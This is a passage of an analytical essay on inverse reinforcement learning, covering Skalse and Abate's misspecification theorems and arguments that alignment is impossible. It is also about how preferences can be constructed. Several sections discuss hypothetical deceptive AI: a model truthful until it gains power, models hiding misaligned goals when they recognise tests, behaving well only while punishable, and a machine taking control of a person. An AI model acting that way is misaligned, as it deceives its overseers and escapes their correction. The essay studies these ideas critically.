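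Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, any change to its reward function that leaves its behaviour the same also leaves the ranking of policies the same. A learner with the right model of the agent therefore recovers the correct ranking of every policy. A learner can infer less from an optimal agent's behaviour, which shows which policies are best but usually not how the others compare.

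### How far apart two reward functions are

Skalse's test compares the sizes of two errors, so it needs a way to measure the distance between reward functions. Subtracting one function from the other and measuring the size of the difference works badly. Multiplying a reward function by a hundred doesn't change the preferences it describes, but by this measure the result is far from the original. A reward function with tiny values also comes out close to its negative, even though the two describe opposite preferences.

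Skalse and Abate use a family of measures called STARC, for standardised reward comparison. In their usual version, they replace each of the two reward functions with the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares among all those that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. They then rescale both to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways.

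In a simple case, the dieter chooses a snack every day and nothing else changes. The first step then amounts to subtracting the average reward. Let the true rewards be 1 for a biscuit, 0 for an apple and −1 for nothing.

| Learned reward (biscuit, apple, nothing) | STARC distance from the truth | What the learner has wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 0 | Nothing except the units |
| 1, −1, 0 | 0.5 | The order of the apple and nothing |
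| 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 | The order of the biscuit and the apple |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1 | The whole ranking |

If θ is the angle between the two standardised functions, the distance is sin(θ/2), so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Skalse and Abate call 0.5 very large and describe the two functions as nearly at right angles. This is a slight overstatement, since a right angle gives a distance of 0.71. In the second row of the table, an assistant that maximised the learned reward would still choose correctly. In the third row, it would serve apples and lose half of the most it could lose.

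The measure is not an arbitrary choice, because it is tied to regret. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The loss in true reward is then never more than

U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance,

for some constant U. A second, smaller constant gives a lower bound, so that for some pair of policies the loss is at least that constant times the same range and distance. Skalse and Abate prove that any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. A critic can't make the bad results disappear by choosing a different ruler, at least while regret in the worst case is what matters. The lower bound applies to some pair of policies, though, and not necessarily to the one that an assistant would end up following.

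### Errors that the standard models survive

Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes, and g the process that really produces the behaviour. If the person's true reward function is R*, the learner sees the policy g(R*). It returns a reward function R_H that would explain this policy if f were correct:

f(R_H) = g(R*).

Skalse and Abate call an assumed model of behaviour, f, ε-robust to misspecification with the real process, g, if the learned reward function R_H is always within a distance ε of the true one, R*. This must hold for every R* and for every reward function the learner could return that fits the behaviour. They also require that g never produces behaviour that f rules out, and that f would get within ε of the truth if it were correct. The last requirement excludes cases where the learner succeeds only because g happens to avoid behaviour from which f can't identify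 the reward function to within ε.

Some errors are harmless. If a learner assumes that a Boltzmann-rational person has a β of 1 when it is really 10, it infers rewards ten times too large but still ranks every policy correctly. Errors in the weight that the causal entropy model puts on randomness are harmless too. The model of a perfectly optimal agent is the most fragile of the three because it is not robust to any error.

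The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error in its assumptions about behaviour if it only has to identify the best policy. It then works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and, in each state, takes the best action most often, such as someone who usually does the best thing and otherwise acts at random. Skalse and Abate prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and a dieter who wants to lose weight but eats biscuits most afternoons does not meet it. So the model works for random slips, even when it assumes the wrong frequency for them, but is not guaranteed to work for the habitual mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann worried about.

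### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

Suppose the learner has everything right except the discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the error, the learner cannot have any guarantee better than a distance of 0.5. Their proof covers every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all three standard ones, and every environment in which actions affect what happens next.

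The loan in the cupboard example shows why. At a discount factor of 0.99, repayments of 100 a day from tomorrow onwards cost 100 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 9,900 in today's terms, and the dieter still receives only 900. In symbols, the shaping term splits into two parts:

0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (0.9 − 0.99)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is ordinary shaping for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, so it has no effect on that agent. The remainder is −0.09 times the potential, or −90 for every day with a bare cupboard. Adding the true reward of 1 gives −89, while a stocked day is still worth 0. An assistant that planned with that discount factor and maximised the shaped reward would always keep the cupboard full of biscuits. Apart from the bracketed shaping, its reward function is −89 times the true one, so the STARC distance between them is 1.

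This happens only if the potential differs between states. If the stocked cupboard also had a potential of 1,000, every day would lose 90 and nothing would change.

The figure of 0.5 comes from imagining two dieters with a discount factor of 0.9, one with the true rewards in the table and the other with the shaped ones. They behave identically, so a learner that wrongly assumes 0.99 has the same evidence about each and must give the same answer for both. Measured at 0.99, their reward functions are a distance of 1 apart, so no single answer can be closer than 0.5 to both. A built-in bias toward certain kinds of answer doesn't help, because the learner must still give one answer for both dieters.

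One could also measure the distance at the dieters' own discount factor of 0.9. The two dieters then count as wanting the same thing, but the learner is still a problem because it treats answers that differ by shaping at 0.99 as interchangeable, and they are not interchangeable at 0.9. Some of the answers that fit the behaviour are far from the truth and others are not, so the theorem shows only that the learner can reach a bad answer in this case, not that it must.

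The smaller the error, the larger the potential needed to reverse a reward. With an error of 0.09, a potential of about 11 cancels a reward of 1, and a larger one reverses it. With an error of 0.001, the potential has to exceed 1,000. The theorem puts no limit on the potential, so no error is small enough to be safe. By the same reasoning, the closer the model is to the truth, the more extreme the reward function has to be before it does damage. Skalse and Abate show that ruling out some reward functions in advance can restore robustness in certain cases.

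A learner needs to know the discount factor exactly, which is difficult. Reinforcement learning researchers often choose one more or less arbitrarily, and it can be hard to work out afterwards which one produced a given policy. People may not have a constant discount factor at all. Many behavioural scientists think that people discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward t days away by something like 1 + 0.1t. Under that formula, a delay from today to tomorrow multiplies a reward's value by 0.91, while a delay from day 100 to day 101 multiplies it by 0.99. A learner that assumes a constant factor will be wrong about at least one of these delays, by about as much as in the cupboard example.

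### Slightly wrong odds, and new environments

Skalse and Abate prove the same limit of 0.5 for a learner that is wrong about the odds in the transition function. Here the hidden change is redistribution. Recall the reward function that gives 1,001 for a morning delivery and −999 for an afternoon one. At even odds, the average is 1. If the real chance of a morning delivery is 49 per cent, the average is

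0.49 × 1,001 − 0.51 × 999 = −19.

An error of one percentage point would make the assistant refuse to place a good order. At 51 per cent, the average would be 21, and the assistant would overrate the order just as badly.

Skalse and Abate extend this result to any policy that can be computed from the long-run values of an optimal agent's actions. A behavioural model learned from data would be just as sensitive if it computed its policy from those values. More generally, redistribution doesn't change any policy's average return, so they expect most sensible models to be unaffected by it.

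These errors come from a learner that misjudges the environment it is watching. The theorems about transfer apply even when the learner makes no such mistake. It can have the right model, discount factor and odds, and infer a reward function that is perfect for the environment it has seen. Someone then uses that reward function in an environment with a different discount factor, or with different odds in just one state. Whatever behaviour the learner observed, it fits two reward functions that are a distance of 1 apart in the new environment.

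This seriously weakens the hope of applying inferred rewards in new environments. It also limits the obvious remedy of observing the person in several environments. The extra environments narrow down the reward function only if the learner knows how each one works and how the person discounts future rewards, and those are the assumptions in which inference can tolerate the least error.

### Opposite wants behind nearly the same behaviour

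So far the learner has seen the person's exact policy. In practice it has to estimate the policy from a limited record, and the estimate will be slightly off. Ideally, small errors in that estimate would cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate show that this happens exactly when, under the behavioural model, reward functions more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart.

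They then prove that no continuous behavioural model does this, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A model is continuous if tiny changes to the rewards cause only tiny changes in behaviour, as both the Boltzmann and causal entropy models are. The proof uses reward functions close to zero. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational dieter with a β of 1 gets 0.001 from eating a biscuit and −0.001 from leaving it. This dieter eats the biscuit 50.05 per cent of the time, and a dieter with the opposite rewards eats it 49.95 per cent of the time. The STARC distance between their reward functions is 1, but after a million observations the sampling error would still be about half the difference between the two percentages.

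This theorem seems less alarming than the others. Skalse and Abate say that people are unlikely to have reward functions so close to zero, and someone who barely cares about biscuits loses little if an assistant gets the preference backwards. But setting a minimum size for reward functions doesn't solve this, because a large shaping term can make the function large while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny. The Boltzmann formula also depends only on β multiplied by the value of each action, so a dieter who cares a thousand times as much but has a β of 0.001 behaves in the same way. Near-random choices may therefore come from someone with no strong wants, or from someone with strong wants who is very bad at acting on them.

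### From a missing guarantee to a verdict

Skalse and Abate draw a fairly mild conclusion. They recommend using IRL cautiously and checking learned reward functions carefully. They also suggest combining behaviour with other kinds of data, designing algorithms that tolerate misspecification better, and having machines optimise conservatively in case the reward is wrong.

In 2025, Skalse himself reached a harsher verdict, that IRL probably fails his test. He said he would not put much hope in it at present, even with help from new breakthroughs in AI. The discount factor concerned him most, because an arbitrarily small error in it can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

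The theorems alone don't justify moving from the mild conclusion to the harsh one, because they show only that a guarantee is missing. Skalse and Abate themselves cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a wrong behavioural model caused large errors in the inferred reward, but these shrank as the model improved. That is closer to the proportional relationship that Skalse's test requires.

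Skalse closes the gap with a view about safety. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, he asks for explicit, quantitative guarantees that rest on assumptions other people can inspect, and he doesn't think purely empirical methods can provide adequate assurance for very powerful systems. Anyone who shares this standard has a strong argument for retiring IRL, because it can offer a guarantee only when the discount factor and the odds are known exactly, and nobody will know them exactly for a human being. But someone who would accept a long record of successful tests can agree with every theorem and keep using the method.

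Skalse also has a reservation about his verdict, because several of the results concern the behavioural models that current algorithms use, and these are very unrealistic descriptions of people. A better model might give different results. The theorem about discount factors requires a model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, which is natural for an agent with a constant discount factor but much less so for a hyperbolic one. The theorem about odds requires an agent that cares only about averages. A person who fears losses would not treat a certain 1 as equal to a gamble between 1,001 and −999, so that person's behaviour could reveal the difference.

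More realistic models would therefore remove some of the blindness that the proofs rely on, but they would also add new numbers that could be wrong, such as how much more a loss weighs than a gain. Skalse and Abate leave such models to future work, so we don't yet know whether small errors in those numbers would do less harm.

### What the verdict covers

Skalse loses hope in IRL as a way of finding out what people want. The theorems are about behavioural models, not particular algorithms, so a cleverer algorithm built on the same model has the same limits. The verdict also casts doubt on safety strategies that depend on IRL. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* mentions cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine works alongside a person and learns the person's reward function from their behaviour. If the machine infers this through a behavioural model,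 a small error in that model may mislead it too.

Skalse treats RLHF as a separate method with its own assumption about people's labels. He would apply the same test to it, since he thinks nobody should trust a reward-learning method that isn't robust to small errors in its assumptions. But IRL could fail this test without RLHF failing it. For example, when people compare two complete answers to the same prompt and the reward model gives each answer a single score, there are no later rewards to discount, so the cupboard argument doesn't apply.

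Skalse does not want to give up on reward functions either. He expects that people will eventually have to give a powerful system something like a reward function and let it optimise, and he regards the sensitivity of IRL partly as a hard problem that can help develop a general theory of reward learning. When a reader of the agenda questioned whether such a theory could tackle the problem of specifying what AI systems should do, Skalse replied that it could come close to solving it. He expects the theory to let researchers prove which form of reward learning can work, or explain precisely why none can.

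## The case that alignment as a whole is impossible

Skalse might give up one method of learning what people want but would keep looking for others. Some authors think no method can align an AI system. Their arguments rely less on theorems about IRL than on older problems, such as Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" and the fact that any finite body of evidence fits many theories.

Whether alignment is impossible depends largely on what "aligned" means. In the online discussion *I consider alignment impossible(yes, literally and completely)*, one contributor complains that some people use the word for an engineering solution that makes current AI safe enough, while others mean a mathematical solution that works in every case. The assistant that orders the dieter's groceries is perfectly aligned if it would not order against the dieter's wishes in any circumstances. It is provably aligned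 if its designers can prove that its errors stay within a stated limit. It is acceptably aligned if its errors, such as buying the wrong biscuits every month, are rare and mild enough to make it reasonable to use. An assistant could be perfectly aligned without anyone being able to prove it.

Vinding (2018) argues in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* that nobody can solve alignment "with any precision", even in principle, partly because people's values differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, sets a much lower bar in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), asking only for a significant chance that anyone survives. He thinks we are failing to achieve even that, but he doesn't claim that it is impossible in principle.

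### A model that behaves well until it has power

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a person wants, given everything the person would do. The philosopher Marcus Arvan asks what a machine will do, given only a sample of what it has done. He published his argument in the journal *AI & Society* in 2024 and summarises it in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Until that moment, both rules produce the same answers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

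1. A language model can meet an unlimited range of prompts and situations, so it could have learned any of infinitely many rules.
2. Researchers can test only a tiny part of that range, and they can't safely test what a model would do with real power over people.
3. Whatever the tests show, infinitely many rules fit the results, including rules that lead to harm later.
4. Therefore nobody can reliably tell whether a model is aligned until it does harm.

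Arvan thinks studying a model's internal workings doesn't help, because that evidence also comes from only a small share of the situations the model could face.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion follows only if the number of harmful rules is a reason to doubt the harmless one. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 94 alignment papers, attributes an even stronger claim to Arvan, that a model is always far more likely to diverge from its apparently aligned rule than to keep to it. The number of rules can't establish this. Suppose we assign a probability of 1/2 to a model always telling the truth. We divide the other half among rules on which it tells the truth for a fixed number of days and then lies, giving 1/4 to one day, 1/8 to two days, and so on. After ten truthful days, infinitely many of the lying rules still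 fit, but their combined probability is only about 0.2 per cent.

With other starting probabilities, ten truthful days would prove very little. If we gave half the probability to "truthful until it has power", no test that withheld real power from the model would lower that probability. The argument therefore depends on whether a model is likely to learn a rule with that exception. Arvan gives a reason to think so, which is that models can recognise tests, and a model with misaligned goals does best by hiding those goals. Experiments could support or undermine this claim about what training does to models, but the infinite number of rules does not support it.

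The same premises apply to people, since a colleague may be honest only until they are promoted. They also apply to every rule a machine learns. A spam filter that has worked for years may have learned a rule that will start to fail next week. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, and if it makes alignment impossible, it also makes spam filters impossible.

Arvan accepts part of the comparison with people. He says we can get "adequately aligned" behaviour from language models the way we get it from one another, through police, armies and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But deterrence works only if a system keeps responding to penalties as it has before, and by Arvan's reasoning no finite record could show that it will. If finite evidence is good enough for deterrence, it may be good enough for safety tests too.

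### Reasoning or training a machine into caring

Matt Lutz, a philosopher who specialises in the foundations of moral reasoning, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Alignment Is Impossible* (Persuasion, 2026). He says a machine could come to care about people either by reasoning its way to morality or by being trained with rewards and punishments. He argues that neither can work, so alignment is impossible.

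On reasoning, Lutz starts from Hume's is-ought gap and stresses that a moral conclusion must also move someone to act. Lutz argues that moral conclusions move people because evolution gave them sympathy, which reasoning then directs. A machine without sympathy could recite Kant's principle that we should treat humanity as an end in itself and still demolish Phoenix to build a solar farm.

He argues that a finite set of training examples fits infinitely many lessons. A model punished for behaving badly in tests may learn not to behave badly, but it may instead learn not to get caught, or to behave well only while humans can punish it. If developers train it not to pave over a simulated Phoenix, it might still pave over the real one, or leave Phoenix alone and pave over Tucson.

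Hume's point, if correct, shows that facts alone don't produce concern for people, but it doesn't stop a designer from adding something to the facts, such as the normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann call for. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) also starts from Hume's gap and adds Isaiah Berlin's view that human values are plural and incommensurable. But Spizzirri concludes only that optimising a machine towards a formal statement of values cannot "by itself" produce robust alignment, which leaves open alignment by other means. Lutz wants a stronger conclusion, so his case depends mostly on the argument about training.

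There, he says that no amount of training guarantees how a machine will act next. That is true, but he needs to show that training can't succeed. An outcome that nobody can guarantee may still happen.

Lutz himself raises the example of children, who also learn from a finite number of rewards and punishments. Most of them turn out fairly decent. His account of Hume suggests that this is because children start with some sympathy and so take certain lessons from their upbringing more readily than others. If so, the difficulty of alignment lies in giving a machine starting tendencies that lead it to generalise as people hope, not in the infinite number of possible lessons.

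In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), the former AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that models trained on large amounts of human text now understand human values "fairly innately". This wouldn't satisfy Lutz, because a model could understand morality without caring about it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, goes further, saying that models inherit humanlike motivations from the text. Only studies of actual models could show whether he is right.

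### Rules that nobody can list

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the most mathematical of these arguments. He begins with what he calls the Enumeration Paradox:

1. We use machine learning because we can't list all the rules for behaving well in a complicated world.
2. A safe system must follow its safety rules in every context.
3. To learn a rule, a system needs a comprehensive set of examples that mark the rule's boundaries.
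4. To produce those examples, we would already have to know how the rule applies in every context, which amounts to writing the list we couldn't write.
5. Therefore machine learning cannot produce perfect safety.

The weak step is the assumption that learning a rule requires comprehensive examples. Machine learning is useful because it often works without them. Most native speakers can judge whether a new sentence is grammatical, though few could write out the grammar. Language models trained on finite text produce grammatical sentences that nobody has written before. If learning a rule required examples of every context, nobody could learn a language or learn what a friend finds hurtful.

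The word "perfect" makes the conclusion easier to defend, since learned rules do fail in odd cases, but it also means the conclusion doesn't rule out acceptable alignment. Yao first calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible, but later says that his results are "not a declaration of impossibility".

### How hard safe systems are to find and to check

Yao supports the paradox with five groups of theorems. In one group, he claims that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters have measure zero, so a randomly chosen setting has no chance of being safe. He argues in a proof sketch that the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is extremely thin and that a tiny change can always carry a system across it. But a region can be large even if its boundary is thin. Suppose a boiler's only setting is its water temperature, and anything above 60 degrees scalds. Every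 setting below 60 is safe, and an arbitrarily small change is dangerous only at 60 itself.

Yao's own simulation supports this. He drew 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 0.01. Safe policies are uncommon at that tolerance, but the chance of drawing one is above zero.

He also estimates that finding a safe setting by random sampling would take around 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ attempts for a network with a million parameters. But training doesn't sample at random. It moves step by step towards lower error, and it finds the settings that let a network translate French, which are also a minute share of the total. This method can work even when the target has measure zero. When a program uses it to fit a straight line to data, usually only one combination of slope and height is best, and the program can get as close to it as anyone likes.

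Another group of theorems concerns checking whether a policy is safe. Given a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, one can build a policy that does harm exactly when the formula is false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ⁿ combinations of answers. A single counterexample proves that it is unsafe, but computer scientists know no fast method that can confirm, for every formula, that there are no counterexamples. In technical terms, checking is coNP-complete. This result is sound, but it rules out only a fast check that works for every policy, and only if no fast method exists, as most computer scientists believe. A developer has to check only one policy, and can try to build one that is easy to check.

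Yao's theorem still demands perfection, although he says the difficulty remains when we tolerate a few errors. It applies only if the tolerance is below the smallest error rate an imperfect system could have. If a system's input consists of m yes-or-no answers and all combinations are equally likely, that smallest rate is 1/2ᵐ. Yao argues that high-stakes uses require an error rate of about one in a billion, and that this makes checking intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But the theorem's threshold falls as the number of answers grows. With 30 answers it is about one in a billion, but a computer can try all the billion or so inputs. With 100 answers it is about one in 10³⁰, so a tolerance of one in a billion is far too lenient for the theorem to apply.

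Above the threshold, developers can test a random sample of inputs. About three billion tests without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. Those tests would be expensive, and informative only if the system met similar inputs in use and didn't behave differently when it recognised a test. Arvan's worry is that these conditions may not hold.

The remaining theorems concern learning, storage and training. For example, Yao argues that a system needs millions of real-world examples to learn to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. This may be true of a system that learns only from disasters as they happen, but developers can also simulate or describe disasters. He also claims that making a system more capable generally makes it less safe, on the grounds that capability depends on broad patterns and safety on sharp exceptions. As he sketches it,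 this is a hypothesis about training, not a proof.

Yao ends with three options. Developers can limit what systems can do so that checking stays feasible, accept risks they can measure but not rule out, or look for designs that are safe by construction. The first would allow provable alignment for limited systems, and the second might allow acceptable alignment for more capable ones.

### When a tiny failure rate is still too high

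Defenders of these arguments can reply that, for a very capable system, an acceptable failure rate may have to be almost zero. Yao makes this precise with a rule from engineering:

F × Nᵅ ≤ k,

where F is how often an accident happens, N is how many people it kills, and α and k describe how much risk society tolerates. Suppose α is 1 and society accepts an accident that kills ten people once a century. By the same rule, it would accept one that kills a thousand people once every 10,000 years, and one that kills eight billion about once every 80 billion years.

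Even fairly hopeful forecasts fall far short of this standard. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent.

A strict standard for catastrophes doesn't imply an equally strict standard for individual decisions. Yao calculates that a system making a thousand decisions a second, with one error per billion decisions, would fail catastrophically every 11.6 days. This calculation treats every error as a catastrophe. If only one error in a million were catastrophic, the same system would cause a catastrophe about once every 32,000 years. The required accuracy of each decision therefore depends on how often errors escalate and whether anyone can stop them before they do.

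Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky fears developers won't have time to do this. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers test aircraft and fix one fault after another.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, Scott Alexander quotes Decker and asks whether this method would work on Decker himself. He imagines Decker as the slave of slow-witted demons, who beat him for mistakes and escape attempts until he stops making them. The demons then plan to create millions of human slaves with superhuman strength. Decker has passed every test, but the demons can learn very little from his good behaviour about what he will do once he is stronger than they are.

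Unlike Arvan's infinite list of rules, the story gives a reason to expect good behaviour to stop when the system gains power. Decker would revolt because he hates being a slave, so the defenders also have to show that training is likely to give machines wants that conflict with ours. Yao argues that a capable system with a misaligned objective will search for the rare cases in which it can exploit our mistakes, so the worst case becomes the normal one. That is plausible for a machine that maximises a slightly wrong reward function, as the boat in CoastRunners did, but it assumes that the machine's objective is already misaligned.

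To get from "very difficult" to "impossible", the defenders also need to prove that even the best achievable system would fail more often than we can tolerate. Yao states a theorem about the minimum risk of a learned policy, but it assumes that safe policies have measure zero, and its conclusion is only that the risk is above zero. That risk could still be lower than one catastrophe in 80 billion years.

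## The case for keeping the framework and narrowing its claims

Yao ends by looking for ways to build AI systems within the limits he claims to have proved. Armstrong did something similar. After he and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone places no limit on what a person might want, he looked for assumptions that would make behaviour informative. Researchers who keep IRL on these terms no longer promise that enough data will reveal a person's values, only that data will narrow the possibilities to a known set if stated assumptions hold.

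### From "IRL must fail" to making it work

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal post on the argument, Armstrong wrote that once we stop assuming people are rational, it seems "IRL must fail". He then noted that we talk about people's desires and irrational habits all the time, and asked what assumptions let us do so. A later repost lacks this ending and finishes on the most pessimistic sentence.

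In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) accepted that inverse reinforcement learning methods can perform well on many well-specified problems. They denied only that these methods could infer a reasonable human reward function without extra assumptions. In the later version, they called the result "no reason for despair" and hoped that a few minimal assumptions, plus enough data, would be sufficient.

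A reader of the repost asked how this hope fitted with the claim that IRL must fail. Armstrong replied that the post was old and that he didn't want to throw IRL out but to "make it work". His statements conflict less than they seem to, because the claim of failure is about a learner that assumes nothing about how people turn wants into actions, while the hopeful statements are about a learner that makes some assumptions about this.

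### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

A normative assumption lets a learner choose between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. Because these pairs predict the same behaviour, no amount of behavioural data can support the assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann say the easiest way to formalise such an assumption is to adjust the prior, the probabilities the learner assigns to the pairs before it has any data.

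Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a spelling bee contestant asked to spell "normative". The contestant says "N, O, A", swears, calls themselves an idiot, blushes and looks at the floor. Anyone watching would conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. A learner without assumptions can't infer this, because swearing and blushing are just more behaviour for a planner to produce. It could if its designers told it to treat expressions of shame or regret as evidence of what a person wants. The same short assumption would also help it interpret burnt dinners and missed trains. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn against making the absence of shame a goal in itself, because a machine with that goal might stop people from trying anything difficult.

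The poker game in their Appendix C shows where such an assumption enters even if we can read a person's mind like a computer program. They write out two programs that Alice might be running:

- The money program estimates her chance of winning from her cards, and calls if the chance is above one half.
- The love program estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour, and calls if the chance is below one half.

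Both programs call in the hand she played, and we can infer what she wants from them only if the number they compute is her estimate of winning. If the number in the money program were her estimate of losing, the same program would describe someone who calls when she expects to lose. We could check which estimate it is by seeing whether the number goes up when she holds better cards. That would tell us what she believes, but we would still have to assume that she wants the outcome her program tests for before it calls, and this assumption is normative.

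We also need an assumption when someone has interfered with the person. Suppose the dieter sees a manipulative advertisement and buys a crate of biscuits. The advertisement may have changed what the dieter wants, which would make the purchase rational, or it may have overridden the dieter's continuing desire to lose weight. Armstrong and Mindermann prefer the second explanation, and define overriding as putting people in situations where their own behaviour causes them high regret.

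They admit that, under this definition, a machine that knows the dieter's true reward function and sees the dieter pursuing it badly can collect more reward by taking control. So even correctly inferring the reward function doesn't make it safe to maximise.

### A programme for constructing preferences

In 2019, Armstrong turned his answer into a research agenda. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of IRL in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the right assumptions. The utility function scores whole states of the world, including the person's own state and history.

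The main assumption is that preferences are located in people's mental models. Someone who thinks "I don't want to go down that alley, in case I get mugged" is comparing two imagined situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. He says openly that treating such thoughts as preferences is a choice, and that nothing in nature forces us to make it. The procedure then runs roughly as follows:

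1. Find the person's partial preferences and how strongly they hold each one. Short hypothetical questions can bring out more of them, but the questions must not push the person towards an answer.
2. Work out what the person's mental symbols refer to, by checking which features of the world they track.
3. Group similar preferences together and extend them to situations the person has never considered.
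4. Put the preferences on a common scale and add them up according to their weights.
5. Let preferences about preferences, such as "I want to be more generous", raise or lower those weights.

Suppose the dieter's liking for biscuits has a weight of 3 and the wish to lose weight a weight of 2. Simple addition would favour biscuits. If the dieter also wishes to care less about biscuits, and this wish halves the weight of the liking to 1.5, the result is reversed. These numbers are invented, but they show how the procedure can favour losing weight even if the dieter eats biscuits every afternoon.

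The agenda narrows the goal as well as the method. Armstrong thinks people's preferences are contradictory and incomplete, so there is no complete utility function for a learner to discover. He wants to construct an adequate one, and he expects many ways of doing this would avoid disaster. This avoids the demand for a single true answer but makes success harder to judge, because there is no true utility function to compare the result with.

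Armstrong gave the agenda at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas that would help other methods. He saw many practical gaps but no large conceptual ones. He added that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who planned to develop AI over a summer, could have said the same about their plan.

One reader thought Armstrong had missed a conceptual gap. People value positive conscious experience, but to extend that preference to every possible world, a machine would need to know which physical systems are conscious. The reader didn't see how standard machine learning could settle this. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and placed the difficulty in the second step, working out what the person's symbols refer to.

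He called the agenda version 0.9. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he then tried the procedure on an invented agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. The example suggested to him that there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. But the designer of an invented agent can stipulate its preferences, so the example doesn't show that anyone can find a person's preferences in their brain.

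### What behaviour establishes when the planner is known

Mathematicians and economists have made more progress by assuming much more about the planner. Their narrower claim is that a learner who knows the planner, the discount factor and the transition function can determine the reward function from a complete policy, to within a known set.

The maximal causal entropy model, which allows for deliberately random choices, gives an exact formula for this set. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states it for a policy that may change over time. For a policy that stays the same, it becomes

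R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the value of being in state s, and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The learner sees π but not V. It can choose any values for V, and each choice gives exactly one reward function that explains the behaviour.

Suppose the dieter in the cupboard example has a discount factor of 0.9 and chooses a bare cupboard 80 per cent of the time, whatever is in it today. The table gives two of the reward functions that fit this behaviour. Reward A sets V to 0 for both a stocked and a bare cupboard. Reward B sets V to −10 for a stocked cupboard and 0 for a bare one.

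| Cupboard today → choice for tomorrow | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stocked → bare | −0.22 | −10.22 |
| Stocked → stocked | −1.61 | −2.61 |
| Bare → bare | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Bare → stocked | −1.61 | 7.39 |

The two columns differ only by potential shaping. This is an instance of a general theorem that behaviour determines the reward up to a potential for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the theorem to a 2002 economics paper and to recent work on IRL. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the data also do not determine the rewards for events with probability zero.

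With 100 states and 5 actions, the learner has 500 rewards to find. The policy supplies 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to one, so 100 numbers remain free, one for each state. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner, which has no information about the planner, has all 500 free.

### Using a second environment

A second environment can remove all of the remaining freedom except a constant, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their theorem works because two agents' choices together can determine the values V, which one agent's choices leave undetermined.

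Suppose a second dieter has the same reward function as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. Under Reward A, this dieter would also choose a bare cupboard 80 per cent of the time. Under Reward B, the figure would be only 7 per cent. More generally, if D is the value of a stocked cupboard minus the value of a bare one for the first dieter, then the second dieter's choices satisfy

log(probability of bare ÷ probability of stocked) = 1.39 + 0.4 D.

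If the second dieter chooses a bare cupboard 90 per cent of the time, D must be about 2. This determines the reward function, except for the constant.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which two or three experts in different environments are enough, and an exact test for experts who differ only in their discount factors. Amin and Singh show that when a learner has to choose experiments from a fixed list, a greedy rule that always picks the most informative one next does nearly as well as the best possible plan.

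The second environment also lets us check the assumptions. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows that no reward function may fit both agents. In the cupboard example, the first dieter's choice doesn't depend on what is in the cupboard today, so the second dieter's must not either. If it does, at least one assumption is false. With 100 states and 5 actions, a suitable pair of environments gives 301 checks of this kind.

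### Why this does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann

A wrong planner can pass every one of these checks. If both dieters always act against their wants, the learner can infer the opposite of what they want and everything will still fit. Cao and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because it takes as given the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has to find.

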